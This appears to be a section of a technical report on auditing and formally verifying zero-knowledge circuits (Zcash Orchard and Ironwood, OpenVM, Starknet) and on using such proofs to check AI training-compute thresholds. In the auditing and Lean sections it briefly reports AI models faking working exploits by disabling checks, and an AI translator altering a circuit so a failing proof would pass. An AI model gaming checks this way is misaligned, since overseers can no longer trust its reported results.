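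Auditors examine only what the client asks them to. NCC Group's review of Orchard and the audits of Aztec Connect's contract and Veil Cash all left out code that turned out to matter. zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* adds that audits usually exclude the setup, although a very simple prompt to an AI model reveals the fault that Veil Cash and FoomCash had. The PSE library with the unchecked selector was also out of scope when zkSecurity audited a client's code, but zkSecurity's AI tool followed that code into the library and reported the fault. PSE already knew about the problem and had fixed it in a later version.

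An audit also applies to only one version of the code. zkSecurity audited a July 2025 version of the proof system for Starknet, a rollup holding about $400 million. Sun reports that developers reorganised the verifier about eleven months later and dropped a length check that the audit had relied on. The new version also left one of the prover's sums out of the challenge hash, as in the Nexus fault. Only an authorised operator could make proofs for Starknet, so outsiders couldn't exploit this. StarkWare, Starknet's developer, corrected the code soon after receiving a report on 5 June 2026.

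Sun's company, Axiom, first wrote that the fault had been there from the start and that the audit had missed it. zkSecurity objected, and Axiom checked the audited version and published a correction in August. Axiom could settle the question only because it knew which version zkSecurity had examined. A regulator would need a record of which versions of its circuit, verifier and setup were audited.

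zkSecurity now considers an audit from three years ago almost worthless in most cases, even if the code hasn't changed, because auditors have much better methods. The firm sells audits, so it benefits if clients repeat them. But Orchard supports its point, since the flaw stayed in the code for four years until a new model helped to expose it.

### AI auditors and the people who check them

zkSecurity's first AI tool, which it tested on Circom code in 2025, was good at comparing a specification with an implementation and at finding small, familiar mistakes. It often pointed at the right part of the code but missed the critical bug there. In one case it found a serious bug and dismissed it because the project's documentation wrongly said that the attack was infeasible. Different runs produced different bugs, and false alarms took up more of the researchers' time than anything else.

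The firm's later results are much stronger. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 1*, report seven confirmed faults in CIRCL, Cloudflare's library of advanced cryptography. One was an overflow like those that threaten a compute total. The library's code for signing a message jointly multiplied numbers in 64-bit integers, which wrapped once about 21 people took part. In another, code that should have split a secret between two parts of an access rule gave the whole secret to one of them. General-purpose models, given instructions by the firm's experts, found six of the seven, and the firm's own AI auditor, zkao, found the other.

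The models judged the severity of these faults poorly, matching Cloudflare's ratings for only two of the seven. They rated four too high and one too low. Cloudflare based its ratings on how each fault affected its own services, so some of its low ratings may not apply elsewhere. For example, it gave a low rating to a fault that let a prover get a false statement accepted, which a regulator using the same code for threshold proofs would rate as critical.

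The firm's broader scan of more than 200 cryptographic projects flagged over a thousand possible faults. Its experts have to check each one before reporting it, which Chaliasos and Pham call the biggest bottleneck. They tried having the models write working attacks to prove their own findings, but the models were good at making attacks appear to work, sometimes by disabling a check or replacing part of the program with a stand-in. In the OpenVM project, they found that validating these attacks took longer than reading the original reports.

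For faults that let a false statement through, a stricter test avoids much of this work by requiring a forged proof that the real verifier accepts. Sun's auditor confirmed the Starknet fault this way, forging a proof of a wrong multiplication that the unmodified verifiers accepted. Nobody needed to assess the model's reasoning, because the statement was plainly false and the verifier was the real one. Threshold proofs suit this test well, because a tester can make up a set of chips, sign readings that total more than the limit, and see whether an AI auditor can produce a proof that passes.

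### Whether attackers gain as much

AI auditing helps defenders only if they find and fix faults before someone exploits them. zkSecurity argues that most attackers adapt faster than defenders. An attacker needs only one fault, so many cheap attempts can be worthwhile even if nearly all of them fail. Cryptographic code used to have some protection because few attackers could understand it, but that is changing. The firm cites the security company PeckShield's counts of hacks across all cryptocurrency projects, which rose from 16 in January 2026 to a record 50 in August. Those figures don't show how many attackers used AI, and most of the hacks had nothing to do with zero-knowledge proofs. August's losses were about half of July's.

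The known AI discoveries in this field have helped defenders. Researchers reported the Orchard, OpenVM, Starknet and CIRCL faults to the developers, who fixed them, and nobody has shown that an attacker used any of them first. But this record is one-sided, because attackers, unlike researchers, don't publish their discoveries.

In AI scans, timing may matter more than skill. *AI meets Cryptography 3* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes a scan of a Bron Labs library that produced 30 findings. The auditors wrote up four, and the developers fixed the rest before the auditors could validate them. Repeated runs with the same model and a similar prompt kept finding roughly the same faults, and Chaliasos and Pham suspect that Bron Labs had run a similar scan and found many of them. These faults were mostly simple typing mistakes, so the pattern may not hold for harder ones.

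If the pattern holds, a developer who runs the widely available tools before releasing a circuit can remove most of the flaws an attacker would find with them. That advantage lasts until someone has a better model or a better way of directing it. Hornby found the Orchard flaw one day after the release of the model he used. Anyone else with the same model and enough knowledge of Zcash could have started the same day.

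An operator attacking a threshold proof has some advantages that an attacker on a public blockchain does not. It makes the proofs itself, so it doesn't need to break into anything. It can test an attack privately on a copy of the verifier, and it has no reason to report an attack that works. The regulator has to find the same fault, confirm it, correct the circuit and replace the verifying key.

The regulator can make it easier for others to search for faults by publishing a test register of made-up chips and genuine signatures on readings whose total is over the limit. It would keep the signing keys secret and pay anyone who produced an accepted proof of a total below the limit. The verifier would separate valid reports from invalid ones, so the thousand-candidate problem would largely disappear. zkSecurity warns that some projects are closing their reward schemes because of a flood of worthless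 AI-written reports, and the closures also shut out people who have found real faults.

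## Zcash Ironwood: what a machine-checked proof of a circuit covers

Audits, automated tools and reward schemes can find faults in a circuit but can't show that it has none. Formal verification aims to do so by stating in a precise logical language the property the circuit should guarantee, then proving that every witness that satisfies the equations has that property. In July 2026, Zcash's developers announced such a proof for Ironwood, the pool that replaced Orchard.

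### What Lean checks

Much of this work uses Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant (Freer and Subramanian, 2026, *Lean*, MIT lecture notes). People write definitions, theorems and proofs in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Once the kernel accepts a proof, it doesn't matter whether a mathematician or an error-prone AI model wrote it.

The toy threshold circuit from earlier is small enough to show the whole process. It has a field prime of 251, a limit of 50, and a 6-bit range check on each of the three slots and on the gap. In Lean, its safety takes four lines:

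```
theorem toy (a b c g : Nat)
    (ha : a < 64) (hb : b < 64) (hc : c < 64) (hg : g < 64)
    (h : (a + b + c + g) % 251 = 50) :
    a + b + c ≤ 50 := by omega
```

Here a, b and c are the slots and g is the gap. The second and third lines are the circuit's constraints. The last line is the conclusion, which is about ordinary whole numbers, and `omega` tells Lean to look for a proof by whole-number arithmetic. A remainder of 50 means the four numbers add up to 50, 301, 552 and so on. Four numbers below 64 add up to at most 252, so their sum must be 50, and a + b + c can't be more than 50.

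If the designer forgets the range check on the third slot, `hc` disappears and Lean can't finish the proof, because 40 + 30 + 226 + 5 is 301, which makes the statement false. If the designer allows 7 bits for the gap, the proof fails again, because 63 + 63 + 63 + 112 is also 301. These are the two attacks on the toy circuit described earlier, and the proof fails even if nobody has thought of them. A uniqueness test would miss the first.

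In Lean, the word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and an axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Anyone relying on a finished proof should therefore check that it contains no `sorry`, see which axioms it uses, and read the theorem itself.

### Two proofs about Orchard

A Lean proof about Orchard was online in early May 2026, weeks before Hornby found the missing constraint. *Formally Verifying the Zcash Orchard Cryptographic Stack*, by the developer oxarbitrage, describes six sets of Lean proofs that range from the elliptic curves up to the halo2 gadgets. The theorems are about formal models of those parts, so if a model of the multiplication uses the right base point throughout, the theorem about it is true whatever the Rust code does.

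zkSecurity made another attempt just after the repair. According to zkSecurity's *Audit of Zcash* (2026), two consultants began a one-week review for the Tachyon Foundation on 8 June and spent a substantial part of it on a Lean version of the whole Orchard circuit. They used Clean, the firm's own framework for writing and proving circuits. They proved soundness and also completeness, which means that honest provers can always satisfy the equations. The proofs contain no `sorry` and one axiom, which gives the number of points on the elliptic curve that Orchard uses.

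The review found no fault that affected the deployed protocol, but zkSecurity describes two limits of the Lean work. The consultants translated the circuit by hand with AI help, and nothing mechanically links their translation to the Rust source, so they could have accidentally proved theorems about a different circuit. They also reviewed and helped write the specification for the top-level circuit, but no person wrote or reviewed some of the specifications beneath it.

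The review also turned up a real fault that the translation had hidden. Orchard uses a hash function called Sinsemilla, which turns a message into a point on the curve. An empty message should give a fixed starting point, Q. In the halo2 gadget, an empty message skips the main loop, and the one remaining equation ties the output's y-coordinate to two values that the prover may choose:

2 · y_Q = (y + v) · (2 · x_Q + w − y²)

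Here x_Q and y_Q are the coordinates of Q, y is the output, and v and w are free. For any y, the prover can pick w to make the last bracket equal 1 and then set v to 2 · y_Q − y. Modulo 97, with Q at (10, 20) and a target y of 7, w is 30 and v is 33. The right side is then 40 · 1, which equals 2 · 20. zkSecurity built a working demonstration in which the real gadget returned −Q instead of Q.

No soundness proof can exist for such a gadget. The AI models that translated it added a requirement that every message have at least one piece, and Lean then accepted the proof. The change did no harm in Orchard, which never hashes an empty message. But it is worrying, because a proof that won't go through is the sign that a circuit has a fault, and the models removed that sign by changing the circuit. zkSecurity nonetheless believes that its process would have exposed any gap in the complete circuit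 with very high probability.

The proof covers halo2's gadgets only as Orchard uses them, so someone who borrowed them for a threshold circuit could not rely on it. For example, if each data centre hashed its list of readings with Sinsemilla, a centre that had been switched off all quarter would have an empty list, and the fault would matter. The review did not cover the library's gadgets for SHA-256, a common hash function that chips might well use when they sign readings, and zkSecurity says those gadgets are known to have serious soundness faults. Another gadget, which multiplies a fixed point by a secret number, lets a prover use different numbers in two multiplications even when the programmer passes the same one to both. In zkSecurity's test, the circuit accepted 5 in one and 11 in the other.

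### From one payment to the whole pool

The Ironwood pool opened on 28 July 2026. It keeps Orchard's circuit structure, keys and proof system but has its own Merkle tree of notes and list of nullifiers (Zcash, 2026). Most of a proof about the corrected Orchard circuit therefore also applies to Ironwood.

Three teams worked on the Ironwood proof for more than a month, and it contains over 2,700 theorems. The property they set out to prove is called balance integrity. In plain terms, nobody can create value inside the pool, so no more can come out than went in. That is a stronger claim than soundness of the circuit, which concerns one payment at a time, and it takes a chain of results to reach it:

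- If the nodes accept a proof, the prover knows a witness that satisfies the constraints. This is the soundness of the proof system, Halo 2.
- If a witness satisfies the constraints, the payment spends a real note, publishes that note's only nullifier, and accounts for all the value it creates. This is the step that failed in Orchard.
- If every payment does this and the nodes reject repeated nullifiers, the pool as a whole can't create value.

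Sean Bowe, a Zcash co-founder, makes the same distinction in The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026). He wrote that soundness of the proof system would have been great on its own, but the teams had succeeded in "eliminating all sources of undetectable counterfeiting bugs" from the protocol.

The word "undetectable" limits the claim. Node software also does arithmetic on public amounts, for example when keeping the turnstile's count. A mistake there could create coins too, but anyone could detect it by running the public record through correct software, as happened with Bitcoin in 2010. In June 2026, Runtime Verification's *Grant Application* proposed a separate Lean proof for this arithmetic in zebra-chain, a component of one of Zcash's node programs, and warned that a bug in the arithmetic could "mint or burn ZEC".

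Balance integrity also depends on cryptographic assumptions that no proof assistant can check. Willems's *ZK Proofs and Pools* gives the standard result for Orchard, which is that Halo 2 is sound if nobody can solve the discrete logarithm problem on its curve (finding k from two points g and k · g) and if its hash function behaves like a perfectly random one. The note commitments also depend on the discrete logarithm problem being hard. According to Zcash, an attacker who could solve it might forge notes that were never in the tree. Ironwood prepares for this by deriving each note's randomness from the note's contents, so that a future system could tell real notes from forged ones. This doesn't make the present pool safe against such an attacker.

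The Ironwood proof goes beyond zkSecurity's June work by covering the pool as well as the circuit, but it is harder to tell how far the proof removed that work's two limits. On 14 July, zkSecurity wrote that it was still working with the Tachyon Foundation on a version that Lean could check mechanically against halo2's constraints, with people reviewing the specification at each level. The Block's report on the launch, two weeks later, gives no detail on either point. Linking the proof mechanically to the constraints was feasible, since Nethermind's *Formal Verification of Halo2 Circuits in Lean* (2025) had already described a tool, Halva, that extracts a halo2 circuit's constraints into Lean.

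zkSecurity's *Audit Reports* lists *Adversarial Testing of the Ironwood Formal Verification*, dated 4 September, more than five weeks after the pool opened. Testing a proof makes sense because Lean's kernel can't check whether a theorem describes the deployed system. A simple test would be to put Orchard's old flaw back into the Rust code, extract the constraints again and confirm that the proof fails. zkSecurity had helped build the formalization, so it wasn't a wholly independent tester.

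### The theorem a threshold circuit would need

The nearest published model for part of a threshold proof is a gate that adds 32-bit numbers, used by the trading platform Lighter. Pedron's *Formal Verification of a Plonky2 Gate* describes how the security firm Zellic verified it. A program ran the gate's Rust code on symbols instead of numbers and wrote the resulting equations as Lean definitions, producing 21 for a gate with two inputs. Lean then confirmed that these definitions agreed with a general version for any number of inputs, so one proof covered every gate size Lighter used.

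The gate outputs a 32-bit sum and a carry. For n inputs and a carry from an earlier gate, the theorem has these conditions:

- All the constraints hold.
- Every input is a 32-bit number, and the incoming carry is at most 15.
- The field prime is greater than (n + 1) × (2^32 − 1) and greater than 2^36 − 1.

The conclusion is that the outgoing carry times 2^32, plus the sum, equals the total of the inputs in ordinary whole-number arithmetic. The condition on the prime prevents wraparound, like the one derived earlier for a sum of counters. Because this condition is part of the theorem, the result does not apply to a field that is too small.

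However, the theorem assumes that its inputs are in range. Other parts of the circuit have to enforce this, and if they don't, the theorem is still true but gives no protection. For example, Pedron found that the gate's documentation omitted its limit of 15 on the incoming carry, and that the code using the gate allowed carries of up to 2^32 − 1. Here the risk was that an honest prover might be unable to make a proof.

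A threshold theorem has to turn all such assumptions into things the circuit checks. Let the circuit have N slots with b-bit usage figures and a k-bit gap, and let L be the limit, with 2^k greater than L and N × 2^b + 2^k ≤ p + L. The theorem would then be as follows. For any public inputs (the limit, the reporting period and the register's fingerprint) and any witness that satisfies every constraint:

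1. The witness contains a list of chips and keys with the public fingerprint, and the slots account for each chip on the list exactly once.
2. Each chip has an opening and a closing reading for that period, and both carry signatures that are valid under its listed key.
3. Each chip's usage is the difference between its readings, times a fixed rate, as an ordinary whole number that isn't negative.
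4. The sum of these usages, as ordinary whole numbers, is at most L.

Part 4 follows from the same argument as the toy theorem, with the condition on p ruling out a sum of L + p or more. The other parts take much more work to prove because they involve the signature equations, the hashes and the switches on empty slots. A version that handled counter resets and recomputation would need further clauses.

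A small difference in wording can keep such a theorem from ruling out overflow. Lean's `.val` function turns a field element into an ordinary number. In the toy field, with slots of 40, 30 and 226, `(a + b + c).val` is 45 because the addition happens in the field and wraps, while `a.val + b.val + c.val` is 296. A theorem about the first expression can be true of a circuit with no range checks on its slots, and a hurried reader could mistake it for the right theorem.

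A soundness theorem also holds for a circuit whose constraints contradict one another, because no witness satisfies them and any statement about all its witnesses is then true. A circuit with a 48-bit limit on cycle counters, like the one described at the start, would satisfy the soundness theorem too, but honest operators could not produce proofs after 39 hours. The regulator therefore also needs a completeness theorem, which guarantees that some witness satisfies the constraints whenever the chips' signed readings meet the rules and the total is at most L. Pedron and zkSecurity both proved completeness as well as soundness.

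### What the theorem would leave unproved

The trusted computing base is everything that has to be right but that the proof doesn't establish. Kolozyan and colleagues divide it into two parts. The first comes from the target and covers which parts of the system the proof models, which specification it uses, and how far the model differs from the code that runs. The second comes from the tools and includes the kernel, the axioms, any solver whose answer nobody rechecks, and the theorem statements. They note that even CompCert, the best-known verified C compiler, needed a careful accounting of this kind.

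For a threshold circuit with the theorem above, a regulator would still be trusting that:

- The program that extracts the constraints into Lean does so faithfully, and the verifying key the regulator uses comes from the same constraints.
- Nobody can forge a chip's signature, find two registers with the same fingerprint, or break the proof system. The December 2026 warning about BN254 shows that such assumptions can weaken after a system is deployed.
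- The verifier software is correct, and the regulator compares every public input with its own records. The Aztec Connect theft needed no fault in the proof, because the contract took the transaction count from outside it.
- The chips count correctly and keep their signing keys secret, and the operator has no unregistered chips.
- The rate that converts cycles into operations is right, and the total it gives corresponds to the one the law counts.

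The last two can't become theorems, because they depend on hardware, inspections and legal judgement. Lean can help with the others. *ArkLib* describes a Lean library for proving proof systems sound, and in principle a team could join such a proof to the threshold theorem, as the chain for balance integrity requires.

How a team models its circuit largely determines what must still be trusted. Kolozyan and colleagues describe the options. An extraction tool stays close to the real constraints but loses the structure of the code, which makes proofs longer. A hand-written model is flexible, but someone has to test that it matches the circuit. A team can also write the circuit directly in the proof assistant, as Clean allows, so there is no separate model that could differ from the code. This last option suits a threshold circuit because nobody has written one yet.

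### No zkVM proved from end to end

A regulator that preferred a zkVM would need more proofs. Kolozyan and colleagues reported in July 2026 that no zkVM had end-to-end formal verification. The most advanced proofs, which cover many zkVMs, show that a zkVM's constraints match Sail, a formal specification of the RISC-V instructions. But the software that produces the witness, the arguments that connect the tables, the proof system and the verifier remained largely unverified. OpenVM's proofs, for example, assume that the argument connecting its tables is sound.

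Work announced since then has covered more pieces but has not connected them all. In August, Axiom published Lean proofs for OpenVM's Keccak and SHA-2 hash function circuits. AI agents wrote the proofs, and to guard against cheating, Axiom used a Lean tool that checks that the finished theorem is the one people asked for. Axiom says people still need to review the extraction and the specification. zkSecurity's *Clean* describes an extension of the framework to connections between tables, the part that OpenVM's proofs assume. StarkWare announced in *Formal Verification of the STRK20 Privacy Pool* (2026) that it had used more than 230 Lean theorems to verify a payment pool, but these cover the pool's own rules and not the zkVM under it.

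RISC Zero's approach is less ambitious but easier to maintain. Its automatic checks on code changes include Picus, the solver-based tool that tests whether the same inputs allow two outputs. This works better for a zkVM than for a threshold circuit because processor instructions have outputs to compare, but an instruction that always gives the same wrong answer would still pass. Nethermind's *Towards Formal Verification of the First RISC-V zkVM* partly addresses this gap with proof-of-concept Lean proofs for selected parts of RISC Zero's circuits.

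Veridise's *Proving the Absence of Soundness Bugs in ZKsync Airbender* describes three analysts' work on Airbender, the zkVM behind ZKsync, from February to April 2026. Picus verified 21 of Airbender's 26 circuits, and the project found three critical soundness bugs, which the developers have fixed. The analysts used fuzzing to check that results were correct, and manual review found faults in the verifier.

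Even with a fully verified zkVM, the threshold program would need its own proof, for instance that its total never overflows a machine integer. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes tools that translate production Rust code into Lean, where AI provers complete the proofs. Kolozyan and colleagues caution that such translators handle only part of the Rust language and that their output has to be trusted, because there is no complete formal definition of Rust to check it against. The compiler that turns Rust into machine instructions must also be trusted, unless someone verifies the compiled program instead.

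### Cost and upkeep

Formal verification used to be too expensive for most purposes. The standard example is seL4, an operating system kernel whose verification took 20 person-years, a figure Anthropic repeats in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026). That post describes a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found.

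The numbers aren't directly comparable because the seL4 team proved that a whole kernel behaves as specified, while the proofs for the 123 libraries cover particular security properties. One of these proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size.

The work on proof systems falls between these two:

| Target | What the proof covers | Effort |
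|---|---|---|
| seL4 | A complete operating system kernel | 20 person-years |
| Airbender | One possible output per input, in 21 of 26 circuits | Three analysts, February to April 2026, with fuzzing and manual review |
| Orchard | Soundness and completeness of a hand-translated circuit | Part of one week for two consultants |
| Ironwood | Balance integrity of the pool | Three teams, more than a month |

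In The Block's *ZEC jumps 12% as Zcash nears mathematical proof against hidden counterfeit bugs* (2026), Project Tachyon, the Zcash group that led the effort, credits AI with cutting work that once took years down to weeks. A threshold circuit needs many of the same parts as Orchard's, including elliptic-curve multiplication, hashing and Merkle paths, plus a long sum. Ironwood is therefore the best guide to the work required, probably months for a few specialists. A regulator could afford that, and several regulators could share one circuit.

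AI has reduced the work of writing proofs much more than the work of deciding what to prove. Kolozyan and colleagues warn that a proof of a vacuous or misstated theorem passes the kernel "while establishing nothing". They also found that developers and auditors had sometimes made vague claims about verified systems, and that closer inspection had exposed problems. For the threshold theorem, someone who understands both the circuit and the law would have to read the definitions behind the four parts line by line, but nobody would have to read the proofs, which may run to thousands of theorems.

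Keeping proofs up to date is a larger problem for zkVMs than for a single circuit. Some zkVMs have several releases a year, and Kolozyan and colleagues found that several published proofs cover outdated code. They add that a guarantee weakens unnoticed unless developers recheck it with every change, and that AI-generated proofs are still poorly suited to automatic rechecking. A threshold circuit could stay the same for years, until someone found a flaw, a cryptographic assumption weakened or the law changed what counts. The regulator could then refuse to install a new verifying key until Lean had accepted the proof for the new constraints.

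## What the cases mean for enforcement

Nine of the faults described so far bear most directly on whether a regulator could rely on a threshold proof.

| Case | What was missing | Time exposed | Who found it | Exploited? | Trace of misuse | What contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin, 2010 | An overflow check on a sum | Under two years | Users who saw the false payments | Yes | Impossible public amounts | A corrected chain |
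| Binance, 2023 | A range check on prices | Days | Security firm Hacken | None known | None | A prompt fix |
| RISC Zero, 2025 | A constraint tying an input to its register | Three software releases | Academic researchers | None known | None in the proof | An emergency stop and a new version |
| Veil Cash and FoomCash, 2026 | The last step of the setup | Eight months or more (FoomCash) | An attacker, then white-hat hackers | Yes | Missing money | Hackers who returned most of it |
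| Dusk, 2026 | A check on four values from the prover | Not published | Two researchers | None known | Only in saved proofs | A code fix |
| OpenVM, 2026 | A check on one hint | Until version 1.6.0 | An AI auditor | None known | None in the proof | A new version |
| Zcash Orchard, 2026 | A constraint on one base point | Four years | A researcher with an AI model | Nobody can tell | None | A freeze, a new circuit and the turnstile |
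| Aztec Connect, 2026 | A public input for the transaction count | Over two years | An attacker | Yes | Missing money | Nothing |
| Aztec 2.0, 2026 | An equation between two copies of a root | Five years | An attacker | Yes | Missing money | Nothing |

In every case except Bitcoin, the fault let the prover choose a value that something else should have determined. Most repairs were small, but some faults stayed exposed for years. Aztec 2.0 was missing one equation for five years while its code was public. BlockSec counts more than two years of exposure for Aztec Connect, starting from the upgrade that let anyone submit proofs, though the fault is older than that upgrade.

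Every confirmed exploit left a public trace. Where misuse would have left no trace, the table has "none known" or "nobody can tell", and those entries would be the same if someone had cheated. The table therefore can't show how often provers exploit such faults.

A threshold proof most resembles Binance's proof of solvency, because in both the organisation that makes the proof gains from a false total and supplies all the private values. Binance's customers might eventually have discovered a false total if the exchange had failed to pay them, but an operator that under-reports its compute doesn't owe the missing operations to anyone, so no one would discover the shortfall that way.

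### What an agency would need from a proof

An agency that clears companies on the strength of a proof needs to know how often a false total would pass. A proof system's security level measures only the work needed to forge a proof by brute force. At 128 bits, the example Kolozyan and colleagues give, that is about 2^128 steps. None of the nine faults required that much work, because the forger could exploit a flaw in the circuit, the setup or the surrounding software instead. Nobody has a figure for the chance that a particular circuit lacks a constraint, and the detection rates of automated tools, which caught about a fifth of known faults in whole projects, don't provide one.

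The agency must also assume that the prover has money and time. The EU's top fine is 3 percent of global turnover, or €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. If its managers put the chance of discovery at 5 percent, the expected fine is €30 million. RISC Zero paid $50,000 for a flaw that would have let an operator prove a total of zero. These figures exclude damage to reputation and possible criminal charges, but a large developer could afford to hire specialists to look for such a flaw and keep it secret.

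Even a perfect circuit would protect only one part of the regime. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the chance of detecting a violation is roughly the chance of detecting it at the regime's weakest point, because a rational cheat would cheat there. If the proof exposed 99 percent of false totals but the search for unregistered data centres found only 60 percent of them, the regime would catch about 60 percent of determined cheats.

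An operator can also hide a violation by splitting a training run between registered and hidden chips. If each set of chips did 7 × 10^24 operations, each part would be below the EU limit of 10^25, but the run would total 1.4 × 10^25. The paper suggests a buffer, such as halving the threshold for each check. An operator would then have to prove a total below 5 × 10^24, and a larger number of honest operators would fail.

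False accusations are a problem even without a buffer. Suppose 50 operators each file four proofs a year, and one of the 200 totals is really over the limit. If 2 percent of honest attempts fail because of a lost closing reading or a range check that is too tight, about four honest proofs will fail for each guilty one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that inspectors could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation. If they presumed the same about failed proofs, they would be wrong about four times out of five, so the agency would have to distinguish failure from refusal. For ambiguous findings, the paper lists increasingly severe steps, starting with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, and finally a temporary pause of the chips or a partial penalty.

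Both sides must also agree beforehand on what the proof establishes. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, points out that hardware can attest only to quantities it meters, such as operations, tokens or running time. EU law counts the operations that went into training one model, and a chip cannot identify which of its operations those are. The specification therefore needs legally binding conversion rules. For instance, one rule could count each clock cycle of a given chip as a fixed number of operations, and another could let an operator deduct recomputation only if the chip has signed the amount. Without such rules, an operator accused of exceeding the limit could dispute the conversion rate, and an agency accused of clearing an operator that cheated could not say what the proof had established.

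### How a regulator differs from a blockchain

A blockchain has to act on a proof at once and usually can't reverse the payment. Rekt reports that Aztec Labs noticed the theft from Aztec Connect after four minutes and that the first public warning came after 86. Both came too late, because the money had left in a single transaction. A regulator, by contrast, receives perhaps one proof per operator each quarter and can reopen its decision years later.

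The regulator also knows who made the proof, so it can demand a new one, inspect the site and question staff. It can replace a verifying key by changing only its own software, whereas Zcash needed miners and node operators to agree, and Aztec Labs could not change anything.

A forger has to keep more people quiet than it takes to make the forgery. One or two cryptographers could alter the proving software, but everyone who knows how many chips a training run used, and for how long, could work out that the declared total is false. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as relatively simple and precedented, but their effectiveness is unclear. Whether a whistleblower programme works depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are, while interviews depend on how well they can lie.

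The regulator's great disadvantage is that a false proof of a compute total leaves no money missing. Galaxy Research observes that a wrong supply in Orchard could eventually show. Owners want their coins back, and the turnstile counts what leaves the pool. ZODL stresses that the supply is protected by this count, not by the percentage of coins that have moved to the new pool. Similarly, a high rate of filing by operators wouldn't show that their totals were true. Compute, by contrast with coins, is used up as it is produced, leaving behind a model, records on the operator's computers, and an electricity bill.

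### Logs, second circuits and keys

Signed logs are the cheapest protection. If 100,000 chips each sign an hourly reading of about 100 bytes, a quarter's log is about 22 gigabytes. An honest operator can use the log to prove its past totals again after someone discovers a flaw. Since Aztec 2.0 was exposed for five years, operators should keep their logs for longer than that, perhaps ten years. They should also file a hash of the log each quarter. Otherwise, if someone later broke the chips' signature scheme, an operator could replace its log with a forged one.

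An operator that had exploited a flaw would have a reason to destroy its log. The rules could count every chip without a log as fully used, which would put an operator with 10,000 H100s far above the EU limit. This would also penalize an honest company whose disk failed, so operators could deposit an encrypted copy of the log with a third party and keep the key. The regulator could then demand the key only when it had grounds to investigate.

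A log's reliability depends on the chips that signed it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the performance counters on current chips were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware, and rates them the weakest of three metering designs against an adversary. A hardware flaw is also much harder to repair than a missing constraint, because it may require replacing the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

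A second circuit, written by another team, would expose some hidden faults. If a total passed one circuit and failed the other, the regulator would know that one of the circuits was wrong, whether or not the operator was honest. The benefit depends on how many mistakes the two teams share. Suppose each circuit has a 5 percent chance of containing a usable flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both circuits have one is 0.25 percent. If a fifth of the flaws are common to both, the chance rises to about 1.2 percent.

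*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) gives a reason to expect two threshold circuits to share mistakes. AI agents in that project built two machine-verified checkers for the output of automated solvers. Different kernels and solvers checked the two checkers' proofs, which made the same error in both less likely. The paper acknowledges that specifications, trusted parsers and reviews had no such protection. It also reports soundness bugs in Verus, a verification tool for Rust, that let ordinary code verify a false result. Two threshold circuits built from one specification would share any error in it, such as a wrong conversion rate, and could also share a gadget library, as Orchard's users shared halo2.

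The regulator wouldn't need to run both circuits every quarter. If logs are retained, it could ask a random tenth of operators for the second proof, or commission the second circuit later and apply it to old readings.

Expiry dates on verifying keys would address the problem that let attackers into Aztec 2.0, where the verifier still held the key of a circuit that the developers had deleted. Each key should be valid only for stated reporting periods, and the regulator should renew it only after a fresh review with current tools. The regulator should also require the current key for every new filing, including late filings for earlier periods. Otherwise, an operator could wait for someone to publish a flaw in an old circuit and then exploit it by filing late under the expired key.

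Someone has to control the list of valid keys. *Resourced Authority* describes a related design in which chips run only under a signed compute licence, and argues that whoever holds the signing key is the real governing authority. It suggests that the key be held by a regulator, an escrow agent or a group of stakeholders who must act together. For threshold proofs, it would be sensible to require several signatures to add a key but only one to suspend it, because a mistaken suspension delays some filings, whereas a bad key could let every operator that knew how to exploit it pass the check.

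### Rewards and a stop switch

Rewards for finding flaws vary widely. Besides the $50,000 that RISC Zero paid, Cantina mentions a $1.1 million programme run by ZKsync, which helped to write Cantina's guide. The guide recommends paying as much for a flaw in a proof system as for a flaw in a contract that creates money. A regulator has no pool of coins on which to base rewards, but it could base them on the fines that a flaw would help operators avoid.

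Rekt's account of the Aztec 2.0 theft describes the dilemma of a well-meaning hacker who finds a flaw in a system with no owner. Publishing it alerts thieves, attempting a rescue carries legal risk, and staying silent leaves the flaw for the next person to find. Unlike an abandoned blockchain project, a regulator could provide a permanent address for reports and a written promise not to prosecute people who test a published copy of the verifier. Rewards would still do little to attract the operator's own cryptographers, whose employer might value the flaw at more than the reward.

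Cantina's guide concludes from Solana's faults that anyone who relies on proofs needs a way to switch verification off, because it is often impossible to detect exploitation directly. Switching it off on a blockchain freezes users' money, but a regulator that stopped accepting proofs for a month would only have to rely on written declarations and inspections, as it does now. When the regulator later asks for new proofs of past totals, it should include the operator that reported the fault. Otherwise, an operator could exploit a flaw for a year and then collect the reward for disclosing it.

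Cantina also recommends regularly sending the verifier proofs known to be invalid. A regulator could include forgeries from past cases, such as a Groth16 proof with a copied α and β. These tests could catch repeats of past mistakes but not new kinds of mistake.

### Electricity as a turnstile

Zcash's turnstile works because it is a second count that doesn't depend on the proofs. Electricity use could provide a similar check on compute totals. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, whereas data centre inspectors would find no physical trace distinguishing permitted computations from prohibited ones. A compute threshold is easier to check because it limits the amount of computation, which affects electricity use.

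An H100 draws up to 700 watts and does at most 989 trillion operations a second. At that rate, the EU limit of 10^25 operations takes about 1,970 megawatt-hours for the chips alone. Chips can do somewhat more work per unit of energy when they run below full power, so a careful regulator might use half that figure. If the meter at a site with H100s recorded less than about 1,000 megawatt-hours in total, the site would be very unlikely to have passed the limit, regardless of its proof. Many small operators could use meter readings instead of a threshold proof to show they stayed under the limit.

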